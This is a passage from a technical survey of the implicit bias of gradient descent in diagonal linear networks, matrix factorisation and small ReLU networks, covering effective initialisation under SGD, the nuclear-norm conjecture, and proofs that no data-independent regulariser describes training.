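where the operations apply to each coordinate separately. Here L is the mean squared error divided by 4, and the integral covers the whole of training. The jth entry of diag(XᵀX/n) is the average of the squared jth coordinate over the training inputs.

The product argument gives the same formula. If a step uses an example with error r, then cⱼ = γrxⱼ. The average of cⱼ² is roughly γ² times the mean squared error (which is 4L) times the jth diagonal entry. Each step takes γ units of time, so ln(αⱼ²) falls at a rate of 4γL times that entry, and ln(αⱼ) falls at half this rate.

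The inputs thus change the rule for choosing among solutions. Suppose two coordinates have average squares of 1 and 9, both start at 0.1, and γ times the integral of L is 0.1. Their effective starting sizes are then about 0.082 and 0.017. In the small-start approximation, the penalty per unit of weight is about 1.6 times as large for the second coordinate as for the first, whereas under gradient flow the two penalties would be equal.

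This description is more informative than a regulariser that merely marks the final answer. The diagonal entries are simple to compute from the inputs. The integral of L depends on the path of training, but Pesme and colleagues proved that for small α it is of order

‖β*‖₁ ln(‖β*‖₁/α²),

where β* is the interpolating solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm and ‖β*‖₁ is that norm. They also tested the formula directly. They computed α_∞ from a run of stochastic gradient descent, then started ordinary gradient descent from those values, and it converged to essentially the same solution.

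Pesme and colleagues' main experiments used 40 Gaussian inputs with 100 coordinates each, and 5 of the true weights were nonzero. Stochastic gradient descent reached a lower validation loss than gradient descent from the same start. They call this a systematic benefit of randomness, but the setting favours stochastic gradient descent. All coordinates have about the same average square, so the effective start shrinks almost evenly and the potential moves towards the plain ℓ1 norm, which suits sparse true weights. If the useful coordinates had much larger average squares than the rest, the formula would penalise them most.

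When the training loss falls more slowly, the integral is larger and the effective start is smaller. Adding random noise to the labels during training has the same effect, because noise of ±2δ at time t adds δ² to L in the integral. Too much noise can stop training from converging.

### Why large steps help one method and hurt the other

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, dropped the continuous approximation. For any sequence of step sizes that leads to a fit, they found that the effective start satisfies

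α_∞² = α² Πₖ |1 − (γₖgₖ)²|,

again coordinate by coordinate, where γₖ is the step size at step k and gₖ is the gradient with respect to β on the examples used in that step. The exact result has a further correction, which they argue is usually negligible.

In one experiment, a network was trained on 20 Gaussian inputs with 30 coordinates, using 3 nonzero true weights and α = 0.1. Larger steps lowered the test loss for stochastic gradient descent but raised it for full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at each step. Larger steps shrank the effective initialisation for both methods, so its overall size cannot explain the difference.

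This happens because the reduction is uneven across coordinates. When β = 0 and there are many standard Gaussian inputs, the full-batch gradient is close to minus the true weight vector. Its squared entries are therefore large on the coordinates that should be nonzero and close to zero on the others, so full-batch descent raises the penalty on exactly the weights that should be nonzero.

With a single random example x, the jth slope is −(β*·x)xⱼ, where β* is now the true weight vector. The average square of this slope is |β*|² + 2(βⱼ*)². If the three nonzero true weights all equal 1, the average square is 5 on the useful coordinates and 3 on the others, compared with about 1 and 0 for the full batch. The reduction is therefore much more even across coordinates with single examples, so the potential stays closer to the plain ℓ1 norm.

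This calculation covers only the first step. In simulations, Even and colleagues observed that the first few steps largely determine the pattern, but they could not analyse the whole path. Just below the largest step size at which training converges, gradient descent oscillates for a long time on the useful coordinates and drifts to a less sharp solution, and accuracy falls further.

For Gaussian inputs with variance σ² in each coordinate, the total reduction in ln(α²) is of order

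γ(σ²d/b) ln(1/α) ‖β*‖₁,

where b is the number of examples per step. Doubling both b and the step size leaves this estimate unchanged, which resembles a common rule for setting step sizes in deep learning.

### Products of more than two weights

A deeper diagonal network uses higher powers, such as βⱼ = uⱼᴰ − vⱼᴰ for D layers. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if all coordinates start at the same size α, gradient flow still tends to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm when α is small and the smallest ℓ2 norm when α is large. But with three or more layers, gradient flow can come close to the ℓ1 solution without α being exponentially small.

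An explicit penalty on the squared lengths of u and v amounts to penalising the sum of |βⱼ| to the power 2/D, which favours sparsity more strongly than the ℓ1 limit does. Vardi recounts that logistic loss does produce this stronger preference in diagonal networks, through a margin defined by the same power, so here the loss function changes the implicit bias as well as the end point of training.

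Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied deeper networks whose initial weights have arbitrary proportions and are scaled towards zero together. The effective weights then become noticeable one at a time. The time each one takes is roughly a distance that depends on its starting weights, divided by a speed that depends on how strongly its input coordinate correlates with the remaining errors.

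In a two-layer network whose weights all start at scale s, this time grows like ln(1/s), and the starting proportions change it by an amount that becomes negligible. In a three-layer network it grows like 1/s, multiplied by an integral that depends on the proportions, so they continue to matter however small the start. The limit of training minimises

Σⱼ (tⱼ⁺βⱼ⁺ + tⱼ⁻βⱼ⁻),

where βⱼ⁺ and βⱼ⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative parts of βⱼ. For deep networks, the costs tⱼ⁺ and tⱼ⁻ are the distances to growth in the two directions. They depend on the starting proportions but not on the data.

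Such penalties can change which inputs the model uses. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two observations and four weights, in which the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20). Halving the penalty on the first weight moves the minimum to (1, 0, 0, −0.71). Their training experiment used a different kind of two-layer network, with a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and high-precision arithmetic, which is far from ordinary practice.

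With finite steps, the data again affect the bias of deeper networks. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves that gradient descent with suitably small steps ends where gradient flow would end from a slightly different starting point, and extends the analysis to stochastic gradient descent. For gradient descent with positive weights, the change in starting point, measured on a transformed scale, is at most proportional to the largest step size times the square of the input matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Earlier results for deep networks needed exponentially small steps.

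### Matrix completion and the nuclear-norm conjecture

In matrix factorisation, the model is a matrix W = AB. When A and B are both d by d, W can be any d-by-d matrix. In matrix completion, each training example reveals one entry of an unknown matrix. The entry's position is the input and its value is the label, so the pattern of observed positions corresponds to X.

If gradient descent trained the entries of W directly from zero, the unobserved entries would stay at zero. Training the factors A and B of W = AB from small initial values fills them in, because each row of A and each column of B affects many entries. The filled-in matrix often has low rank, meaning that few of its singular values are nonzero. In a rank-1 matrix, for example, every row is a multiple of a single row.

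In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training from very small initial weights selects the fitting matrix with the lowest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. This would extend the ℓ1 result for diagonal networks, with singular values in place of weights. They proved it for observation matrices that commute, meaning their order of multiplication does not matter. Matrices that represent observations of single entries generally do not commute.

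Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a 2-by-2 problem in which low norm and low rank conflict. The observed upper-right and lower-left entries are 1, the observed lower-right entry is 0, and the upper-left entry, x, is missing. The nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), which is lowest at x = 0. The two singular values always multiply to 1, so as x grows in size, one tends to infinity and the other to zero, and the matrix gets closer to rank 1 without reaching it.

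Every exact fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. Under gradient flow from a balanced start, where AᵀA = BBᵀ, the determinant of W cannot change sign. Many common random starts give W a positive determinant half the time, and training can then approach an exact fit but never reach one at finite weights. For example, when the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the lower-right entry is 0.01, the determinant is positive only if x exceeds 100. If the determinant is positive, x and every norm of W must grow without bound as the training loss tends to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for two or more factors and suggested that low rank describes the bias better.

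Minimising rank and minimising nuclear norm conflict only for some observed values. If the 0 is replaced by a positive number ε, the rank-1 completion has x = 1/ε. When ε is below 1, the nuclear norm is lowest at x = ε, so with ε = 0.01, minimising rank gives x = 100 and minimising nuclear norm gives x = 0.01. When ε is at least 1, both rules give x = 1/ε, and we could not tell them apart from the experiment.

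### When the pattern of observations changes the preference

*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) found that the outcome depends on whether the observed entries are connected. Two entries are linked if they share a row or column, and a set is connected if a chain of links joins every pair of entries in it. For example, the three entries in Razin and Cohen's problem are connected, but the two diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 matrix are not.

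Suppose the observed entries are 1 in the upper left and 4 in the lower right. The first is the inner product of row 1 of A and column 1 of B, and the second is that of row 2 and column 2. The two pairs train independently. From a tiny random start, the row and column in each pair converge to nearly the same vector, with length 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The random start determines the angle θ between the two pairs' vectors, and both missing entries are 2 cos θ. The completed matrix always has nuclear norm 5, the lowest possible, but it has rank 1 only if the vectors are parallel.

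A third observation, 1 in the upper right, connects the first two. The nuclear norm is now lowest when the lower-left entry is 1. The matrix has rank 1 only if that entry is 4, although this raises the nuclear norm to about 5.8. Training from very small initial weights tends towards the rank-1 matrix.

These two problems meet the test for a preference that itself depends on the data. From the same start, one for which θ is 60 degrees, training converges to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 4) when there are two observations, and to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (4, 4) when there are three. Both matrices fit both datasets.

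Bai and colleagues tested every pattern of observations in 3-by-3 matrices and found that training reached the lowest possible rank when the pattern was connected but not when it was disconnected. Random patterns in 4-by-4 matrices gave similar results. For disconnected patterns, training reaches the lowest nuclear norm only when every connected group fills a complete block of rows and columns. For other disconnected patterns, it generally reaches neither the lowest rank nor the lowest nuclear norm.

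The order of learning helps explain the difference. When training starts from very small weights, the rank of W rises one step at a time, pausing before each increase. In the connected cases examined, W was close to the best fit of its current rank at each pause. In disconnected cases, the model learns the groups separately and they generally do not align, so W needs a higher rank to fit them all.

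An earlier theory equated this process with greedy low-rank learning, an algorithm that adds one rank at a time and fits the data as well as it can before adding another. The two can differ on disconnected patterns. In a 3-by-3 example from Bai and colleagues, the greedy algorithm filled the missing entries with zeros, while gradient descent filled them with values that depended on the random initialisation.

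They proved the nuclear-norm result for complete blocks, assuming that training converges to a fit as the starting scale tends to zero. The low-rank result for connected patterns rests mainly on experiments. Their theorem on minimum rank assumes that training finds the best fit at every rank, and they have not shown that connectivity guarantees this. The starting scale must also be small. In a 4-by-4 example with one missing entry and a lowest possible rank of 3, larger starting scales almost always gave rank 4, and the fourth singular value shrank towards zero only as the starting scale decreased.

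## Can the bias of a ReLU network be written as a function of its weights?

Even for a single ReLU neuron, the bias cannot be written exactly as a function of the weights. Vardi and Shamir proved this for gradient flow with squared loss, starting from zero. They showed that any function of the weights that training minimises on every dataset, among the solutions that fit the data, must have the same value at all nonzero weights, so it cannot distinguish one nonzero solution from another. The length of the weight vector still describes the bias approximately, since training reaches a solution at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data. The bias also depends on the data in matrix completion, where adding an observation can change which of two perfect solutions training reaches.

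### Neurons with and without a flat part

A neuron predicts σ(w·x), where σ is a fixed function called the activation. If σ is strictly monotonic, different values of w·x always give different predictions. Leaky ReLU is an example: it multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of setting them to zero. Fitting a label y then means solving w·x = σ⁻¹(y), a linear equation in the weights. The gradient of half the squared training loss is

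Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of inputs, as in linear regression. The argument for linear regression therefore carries over. If gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the fit nearest to the starting point.

This argument fails for ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), when an example has label 0. Any w with w·x ≤ 0 fits such an example, so the label imposes an inequality instead of an equation. Suppose w·x is below zero at the solution nearest the initial weights. Removing the example would not change that solution, so the solution equals the initial weights plus a weighted sum of the other inputs. But gradient flow may have added a multiple of x earlier, while w·x was still positive, and later training need not undo it.

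### Three examples that move the end point

Vardi and Shamir turned this into a problem with three weights and three examples:

- input (3, −1, 0), label 16
- input (4, 2, 0), label 18
- input (0, γ, γ), label 0

The two positive labels force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The zero label then requires γ(w₃ − 1) ≤ 0, which holds for every w₃ up to 1. The minimum-norm solution is therefore (5, −1, 0) for every γ. Gradient flow from zero reaches this solution when γ = 0, but the final w₃ lies between −0.045 and −0.035 when γ = 1, between −0.12 and −0.1 when γ = 2, and between −0.22 and −0.2 when γ = 5.

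The displacement arises because w₂ first rises, although it must end at −1. At w = 0 the velocity is 16 × (3, −1, 0) + 18 × (4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0). When γ = 0, w₂ reaches about 0.42 before it falls. When γ is positive, this rise makes the prediction for the zero-label example positive, and the gradient from that example lowers both w₂ and w₃ at a rate of γ²(w₂ + w₃). Meanwhile, the two positive-label examples pull w₂ down towards −1. Once w₂ + w₃ reaches zero, the neuron switches off for the zero-label example, which has no further effect. The other two inputs have a zero in the last coordinate, so they cannot bring w₃ back to 0.

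A larger γ makes the push stronger, but it also holds w₂ down, which limits the error that causes the push. Solving the equations for very large γ shows that w₃ levels off at about −0.23.

Every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits all of these datasets, and the labels and the initialisation never change, so which perfect solution training reaches depends on the inputs. At γ = 5, the trained weight vector is less than 0.1% longer than the minimum-norm solution, but the difference can still change predictions. On the new input (0, 0, −1), the minimum-norm solution predicts 0 and the trained neuron predicts about 0.21.

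### Why every candidate regulariser must be constant

Suppose that on every dataset, gradient flow converges to a fitting solution with the lowest value of some function R(w). The end points for γ = 0 and γ = 5 fit both datasets, so R must have the same value at both. This leaves many possible functions, but Vardi and Shamir constrain R further by changing the data in two ways. Rotating all the inputs keeps their inner products the same, so the training path rotates with them. Multiplying the labels by a positive number multiplies the path by that number.

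The pair of end points can thus be moved anywhere. For any nonzero vector w, R stays the same after a step at a right angle to w of about 4% of the length of w, which is the ratio of 0.21 to the length of (5, −1, 0). R is also no lower anywhere else along the ray in that direction, because all those points fit the rotated and rescaled data too.

If two vectors of equal length are close together, steps of this size can lead from both to a common point, so R is equal at both. A chain of such pairs connects any two vectors of the same length, so R can depend only on length.

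Each step also lengthens the vector by a little under 0.1%, so about 800 steps double its length. R never falls as the length grows along the ray, and it cannot rise either, because further steps always lead to a still longer vector at which R has its original value. R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at zero. Adding zeros to the end of each input extends the proof to more than three weights.

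The theorem is strong in that it doesn't require R to be continuous or convex, and it allows R to have ties. But it requires the same R to work for every dataset, including all rotations and rescalings of the three examples, so a simple rule might still hold for a narrower family of inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover logistic loss, under which the weights grow without limit.

### The slope of ReLU at zero

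Training starts with the weights at zero, so the input to ReLU is also zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Vardi and Shamir set the slope at zero to 1 in their proofs and note that any positive value would work. If the slope there were 0, the weights would never move. In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that Vardi and Shamir's result depends on this choice and on starting the weights at zero.

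The displacement does not depend on the convention. If training starts at a point such as (0.001, 0.0001, 0) and γ is positive, the neuron is active on all three examples, so its slope is unambiguous and the path stays close to the one from zero. The theorem depends more heavily on starting at zero, because rotating the data leaves zero fixed but changes a nonzero start's position relative to the data. From (−0.001, 0, 0), for example, the neuron is inactive on both positive-label examples and training never begins.

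*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) instead handles the kink by defining gradient flow through Clarke subgradients, which allow any weighted average of the gradients just beside the kink. Under this definition, gradient flow that starts at zero can either follow the path that Vardi and Shamir study or stay at zero forever, so the definition does not determine which end point to explain.

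### The limit is at most twice as long as necessary

Vardi and Shamir also proved a positive result for any activation that never decreases, including ReLU. Let w* be a solution that fits the data. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance from w to w* changes at the rate

−Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)) σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ).

When σ is nondecreasing, the first and last factors cannot have opposite signs and the slope cannot be negative. Every term of the sum is therefore nonnegative, so the distance to w* never grows.

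If training converges to a perfect fit, that fit is therefore no farther from w* than the start was. By the triangle inequality, it is at most twice as far from the start as w* is. If training starts from zero, the weight vector it finds is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits.

This may be enough for good predictions. Standard guarantees on test error require an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, not the shortest possible vector. If a neuron with small weights can produce the labels, gradient flow finds one whose weights are not much larger, even without early stopping. In the three-example problem, the learned weights are much closer to the minimum length than the factor of two allows.

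### With a trained output weight, only balance survives

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one hidden neuron and predicts v·σ(w·x), where training adjusts both w and v. For this network, a data-independent regularity does exist. Write rᵢ for the error on example i. Gradient flow on half the squared loss gives

dv/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ) and dw/dt = −v Σᵢ rᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ.

For ReLU, zσ′(z) = σ(z), so w·dw/dt = v·dv/dt. The difference |w|² − v² therefore stays constant, as Du, Hu and Lee showed in 2018 for more general networks. If training starts with w = 0 and a very small positive v, the two layers end up nearly equal in size.

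Vardi and Shamir argue that no other preference of this kind exists. They conclude that, in the limit of very small initialisation, any regulariser must be constant on the balanced weight settings with positive v. This is plausible because balance leaves only the product vw to determine, and that product behaves much like the weights of a single neuron, in that it rotates with the inputs and scales with the labels.

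The conclusion is less secure than the single-neuron theorem, because it assumes that the displacement persists as the starting v tends to zero. The support for this assumption comes from simulations of gradient descent with a step size of 10⁻⁵ on the datasets with γ = 0 and γ = 5, using starting values of v between 1 and 10⁻⁵. The training loss fell below 10⁻¹⁵ in every run. For γ = 5, the last coordinate of vw appeared to approach a negative limit.

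Balance is a weak preference because it favours neither small nor sparse weights, so it gives no reason to expect good predictions. The result also indirectly constrains larger networks, because a regulariser that covers ReLU networks of every width would have to be constant across balanced weight settings when the width is one. This rules out norms and measures of sparsity, but a regulariser that applies only to wide networks could still exist.

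In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) defined a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow on every dataset. The gradient of such a function must be perpendicular to every direction in which some example could move the weights. They used this condition to compute the maximum number of independent laws, and found that the known balance laws were the only ones for the ReLU architectures they examined.

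Marcotte and colleagues call conservation laws a weak form of implicit bias, and the absence of further laws does not rule out a regulariser. Linear regression, for example, has no conservation laws, because for every direction there is an input that can move the weights along it. Yet training from zero always finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data. Conservation is exact only under gradient flow, and training with finite steps and random subsets of the examples preserves balance approximately.

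### Smooth activations

There are obstacles other than the flat part of ReLU. Zhang and colleagues studied networks with one hidden neuron and a smooth activation, and they allowed the regulariser G to depend on the starting point as well as the end point. They say G fully characterises the bias if the limit of training is always the unique fitting solution with the lowest G, and weakly characterises it if the limit always has the lowest G among fitting solutions, possibly tied with others. A constant function satisfies the weak definition for any algorithm, so that definition is informative only when G varies.

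The paper describes two situations that restrict G. In one, which it calls two-point overlapping, two datasets share two perfect solutions, but training from the same starting point reaches a different solution on each dataset, as in the three-example ReLU problem. Full characterisation is then impossible, and under the weak definition G must be equal at both solutions.

Their numerical example uses the sigmoid activation, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the model outputs a/(1 + e^(−wx)) for input x. Both training runs start at w = 0.922 and a = 2.868. One run trains on a single example with input 1 and label 1, and the other on a single example with input 12.307 and label 1.400.

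On the input 12.307, the sigmoid is nearly flat at the start, so training changes little except a and ends near (0.92, 1.40). On the input 1, the sigmoid has a noticeable slope, so training lowers both numbers and ends near (0.08, 1.92). Each end point fits both examples to within rounding. Because the sigmoid is strictly monotonic, training would have reached the nearest solution if the output weight had been fixed, but training the output weight as well is enough to remove that guarantee.

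In one-point overlapping, training on several datasets from the same start reaches the same end point, but from different directions. With a single training example, gradient flow typically meets the set of fitting solutions at a right angle. If G is smooth and the end point minimises it over that set, G's gradient there is also perpendicular to the set, so it lies along the direction of arrival. That direction differs between datasets, so the gradient must be zero. This rules out the distance from the start, for example, because its gradient is nonzero everywhere except the start.

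Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. They started training at w = 0.3 and a = 1, with labels chosen so that w = 0.3 and a = −1 would fit them. Training reached that setting by a different path for each of the inputs 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8. Along each path, w depends only on a², so it returns to its original value when a reaches −1.

The theorems based on these two situations differ in scope:

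| Situation | Activations covered | What the theorem excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point overlapping | Specially constructed, with as many derivatives as desired | Full characterisation by any data-independent function |
| One-point overlapping | Every positive, differentiable and strictly increasing activation, including sigmoid and softplus | Smooth regularisers that are strongly convex |

The stronger conclusion thus applies to activations built for the purpose. A converging path uses only part of the activation's range, so one can fix the activation on the part that one dataset uses, then choose its values elsewhere to steer training on another dataset. By repeating this, Zhang and colleagues obtained activations for which no smooth G that depends only on the difference between start and end gives even a weak characterisation, because such a G would have to be constant.

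The proofs use datasets with a single example. The one-point result extends to a hidden layer of any width, but the authors did not know how to extend it to deeper networks or larger datasets. They expect the two-point construction to be easier to generalise. They found that, for common activations with a single input coordinate, slightly changing the training example generally does not produce two nearby end points that fit both versions. A data-independent rule might therefore still work over a narrow range of datasets.

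These results are consistent with the exact regularisers for diagonal linear networks, which also train products of weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) proves that gradient flow becomes mirror flow on the effective weights when the parametrisation commutes. Roughly, a parametrisation commutes if small steps along the gradients of two effective weights lead to the same point in either order. The mirror flow's potential then depends only on the initialisation and the parametrisation. A single ReLU neuron meets this condition because its weights are their own effective weights, but it still lacks a regulariser because its predictions are not linear in those weights.

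### What the convex counterexamples add

Dauber and colleagues showed that these failures can occur even when the training loss is convex, which a neural network's generally is not. In stochastic convex optimisation, each example defines a convex loss on the weights, and the aim is a low average loss over the distribution that produces the examples. With a suitable step size, one pass of stochastic gradient descent over T examples provably achieves an excess loss that shrinks like 1/√T.

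Their basic example, in which the perfect solutions form a half-line starting at (0, 1), works much like the ReLU neuron. At first, the end of the half-line determines the gradient, which pushes the weights sideways as well as upwards. Once the weights have moved far enough, the end of the half-line no longer affects the gradient, which then points straight up, but the sideways displacement remains. Under gradient flow with their choice of loss, the weights end at about (0.19, 1), although (0, 1) is nearer to the start.

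The theorems depend on whether one chooses the regulariser or the distribution first. If the regulariser has to be the same for all distributions, one can choose it first and then build a problem on which it fails. The full line and the half-line are such problems for strongly convex regularisers, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Dauber and colleagues also bounded the size of the failure by showing that some other point has no higher training loss than the output of stochastic gradient descent and a penalty that is lower by an amount proportional to the curvature.

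The result also holds for any regulariser that has a minimum of zero, varies away from the origin and penalises more than isolated points. The last condition excludes a function that is 0 everywhere except on a negligible set of points that training never visits, where it is 1. The guaranteed difference in penalty then depends on the regulariser and can be very small.

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, object that stochastic gradient descent might therefore still minimise such a regulariser approximately. They add that explicitly penalising the squared length of the weights learns as well as stochastic gradient descent in this setting. To get a clearer separation, they require only the average loss to be convex, rather than the loss on each example. For every regulariser fixed in advance, they find a problem on which minimising the training loss plus the penalty leaves a constant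 excess loss, however many examples there are, while stochastic gradient descent still learns at the 1/√T rate.

Their construction uses more than 2ⁿ weights for n examples. Each example has a sign, positive with probability 0.6, and a random set of coordinates. With that many coordinates, one is quite likely to occur by chance in every negative example and in no positive one. Putting weight on this coordinate lowers the training loss but raises the true loss. A squared-length penalty strong enough to prevent this also pulls the weights away from the correct answer. The result holds even if the strength of the penalty depends on the sample.

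If the regulariser may vary with the distribution, the half-line example is no longer a counterexample. Its distribution contains only one loss function, so training always returns the same point, and a regulariser can be chosen to have its minimum there. Dauber and colleagues therefore needed an example where the point returned depends on the random sample. They divided the coordinates into pairs and let each example move one pair in one of two directions, chosen at random. Both directions lead to the same training loss. They change the pair's final position by only about the step size, η, but over roughly T pairs the squared distance between two possible outputs grows to about Tη², which is a constant when η is about 1/√T.

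A strongly convex function cannot be close to its lowest value at two distant points. So for any strongly convex regulariser chosen for this distribution, training fails to minimise it on at least a tenth of samples. The proof works only if the number of weights exceeds a tenth of the number of examples. Dauber and colleagues left the question open for problems with convex losses and far fewer weights than examples.

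Regularisers that allow ties are harder to rule out, because many outputs can share the lowest value. Dauber and colleagues proved only that such a regulariser is not enough to explain good predictions. They considered the set of weight settings that match or beat the output of training on both training loss and penalty. With probability at least 1/10, this set is so rich that, for some distribution of convex losses, one of its members can fit 2T new examples perfectly and still have a substantial true loss.

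That distribution may differ from the one that produced the training data. Every setting in the set could predict well on the original problem, as Dauber and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem therefore affects explanations that rely on the regulariser alone, but not those that combine it with facts about the data.

### Approximate and data-dependent descriptions

Besides regularisers that depend on the data in a simple way, Vardi and Shamir suggested looking for ones that hold only approximately. Their factor-of-two bound is one example, and *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) extends the idea to networks with many hidden neurons. It recounts that when the inputs are perpendicular and the hidden layer is not extremely wide, gradient flow from a very small start usually misses the minimum-norm solution, but proves that, with high probability, the norm is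 still within a constant factor of the minimum. Such an approximate regulariser limits the size of the weights but does not determine individual predictions, as the input (0, 0, −1) showed.

A data-dependent description has to avoid the trivial recipe of marking whichever weights training returns. For a single ReLU neuron, the gradient formula suggests a more informative one. Suppose training reaches a perfect fit, and consider the examples on which the neuron ends up switched off. Let cⱼ be the total multiple of input xⱼ that such an example added to the weights before that happened. The end point is then the nearest solution of the remaining equations, measured from the shifted start

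w(0) + Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ.

In the three-example problem with γ = 5, the shifted start is about (0, −0.21, −0.21), and the nearest point to it with w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1 is (5, −1, −0.21). Stochastic gradient descent on diagonal networks can be described similarly, since the data change the effective start and training then follows a fixed rule.

This description is exact, but it predicts the outcome only if we can estimate the coefficients cⱼ without following the whole path. In the three-example problem, they depend on how far w₂ overshoots, which depends on the labels and the angles between the inputs. Lai and colleagues regard that problem as a worst case, and their own description of the end point relies on the inputs having enough dimensions.

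## What do ReLU networks learn when the inputs are nearly orthogonal, or correlated?

No informative function of the weights describes the bias of even one ReLU neuron on every dataset, but the bias can be simple for particular kinds of data. The Gram matrix XXᵀ shows which kind a dataset is. If the inputs are orthogonal, the matrix is diagonal and each example acts on a neuron separately. Random high-dimensional inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the off-diagonal entries are small and the examples interact only weakly. If the inputs are strongly correlated, neurons that start in different directions can end up pointing the same way, and the network may then never fit the data.

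### Orthogonal inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which predict Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x). Gradient flow on squared loss trains both layers. The weights start at random values of a very small scale s, with |aⱼ| equal to the length of wⱼ. If rₖ is the label minus the prediction on example k, then

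dwⱼ/dt = aⱼDⱼ, where Dⱼ = (1/n) Σ rₖxₖ over the examples on which neuron j is active.

When the inputs are orthogonal, example k can change wⱼ·xₖ, the inner product of neuron j's weights with xₖ, but not the neuron's inner product with any other training input. Suppose the neuron has a positive output weight and is active on example k, which has a negative label. Example k pushes wⱼ·xₖ down to zero, and no other example can make the neuron active on xₖ again. The neuron then stays active only on examples whose labels match the sign of its output weight.

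Training then goes through several phases. At first all the neurons are tiny, so the predictions are close to zero and the errors are close to the labels. A neuron's length grows exponentially, but from such a small start that it takes a time proportional to ln(1/s) to become noticeable. Its direction changes much sooner. Neurons with positive output weights that start out active on every positive-label example turn towards

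D₊ = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the positive labels.

The corresponding negative neurons turn towards −D₋, where D₋ is the same sum over the negative labels.

Suppose D₊ is the longer of the two vectors. The neurons along D₊ then grow first, and the sum u of their squared lengths follows

du/dt ≈ 2|D₊| (1 − u/(n|D₊|)) u.

This is exponential growth that levels off at u = n|D₊|, where the network fits all the positive labels. The neurons stay aligned as they grow because, at any given time, the network's prediction on each positive-label example is the same fraction of its label, so the errors remain proportional to the labels. The training loss then barely changes until the neurons along −D₋ grow large enough to affect it, after a total time of about ln(1/s)/|D₋|. These neurons fit the negative labels in the same way, and the weights converge.

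Boursier and colleagues illustrated this with two examples: the input (2, 1) with label 1, and the input (−0.5, 1) with label −1. The second coordinate is always 1, so it acts as an intercept. With 60 neurons, gradient descent left the first flat stretch after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. This agrees with the theory, since |D₋| is half of |D₊|. As a function of the first coordinate x, the limit is

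σ(0.4x + 0.2) − σ(0.8 − 0.4x),

which has slope 0.8 between the two training points and 0.4 outside them. A straight line would also fit both points, but training does not select it.

### Why the limit has minimum norm

In the limit as the initialisation shrinks to zero, these weights have the smallest Euclidean norm of any that fit the data. The squared norm of all the weights is Σ(aⱼ² + |wⱼ|²), which is at least 2Σ|aⱼwⱼ|, with equality when |aⱼ| = |wⱼ| for every j. Minimising it therefore means fitting the labels with the smallest sum of the norms of the vectors aⱼwⱼ.

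Suppose two orthogonal inputs of length 1 have labels 3 and 4. One neuron can fit both with a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5, whereas two neurons that fit one label each need a total length of 3 + 4 = 7. By the triangle inequality, splitting labels of the same sign between neurons never reduces the total length. The best network therefore uses one direction, D₊, for all the positive labels and another, −D₋, for all the negative labels. In the two-point example, the total length is about 1.34, compared with 2 for the straight line written as two opposite neurons.

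The result requires at least one neuron with a positive output weight to be active at initialisation on every positive-label example, and one with a negative output weight to be active on every negative-label example. A random neuron is active on each orthogonal input with probability 1/2. With 20 positive examples, only about one neuron in 2 million has a positive output weight and is active on all of them, so the width must grow exponentially with the number of examples. The proof also requires the initialisation scale to shrink exponentially with the number of examples, although in experiments larger initialisations also seemed to lead to minimum-norm solutions.

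### Fewer neurons learn in stages

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* describes training at more realistic widths. In the limit of small, balanced initialisation, the training loss stays flat for long periods and falls abruptly each time a new neuron grows. A short algorithm predicts the order and timing of these events without training the network.

Each neuron starts with the examples that activate it and whose labels match the sign of its output. On a logarithmic scale, its size rises from −1 to 0 at a rate equal to the square root of the sum of the squared labels of those examples that the network has not yet fitted. Time is measured in units of n ln(1/s). The first neuron to reach 0 grows suddenly and fits all its remaining examples. The other neurons then turn away from those examples and grow more slowly.

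Suppose four orthogonal inputs of length 1 all have label 1. Neuron A starts out active on examples 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B on examples 3 and 4. A rises at rate √3 and reaches 0 at time 0.58, fitting its three examples. By then B has risen at rate √2 to −0.18. Only example 4 is left to fit, so B continues at rate 1 and fits it at time 0.76. The total length of the vectors aⱼwⱼ is √3 + 1 ≈ 2.73, while the minimum is 2. A neuron active on all four examples would have reached 0 at time 0.5 and achieved the minimum.

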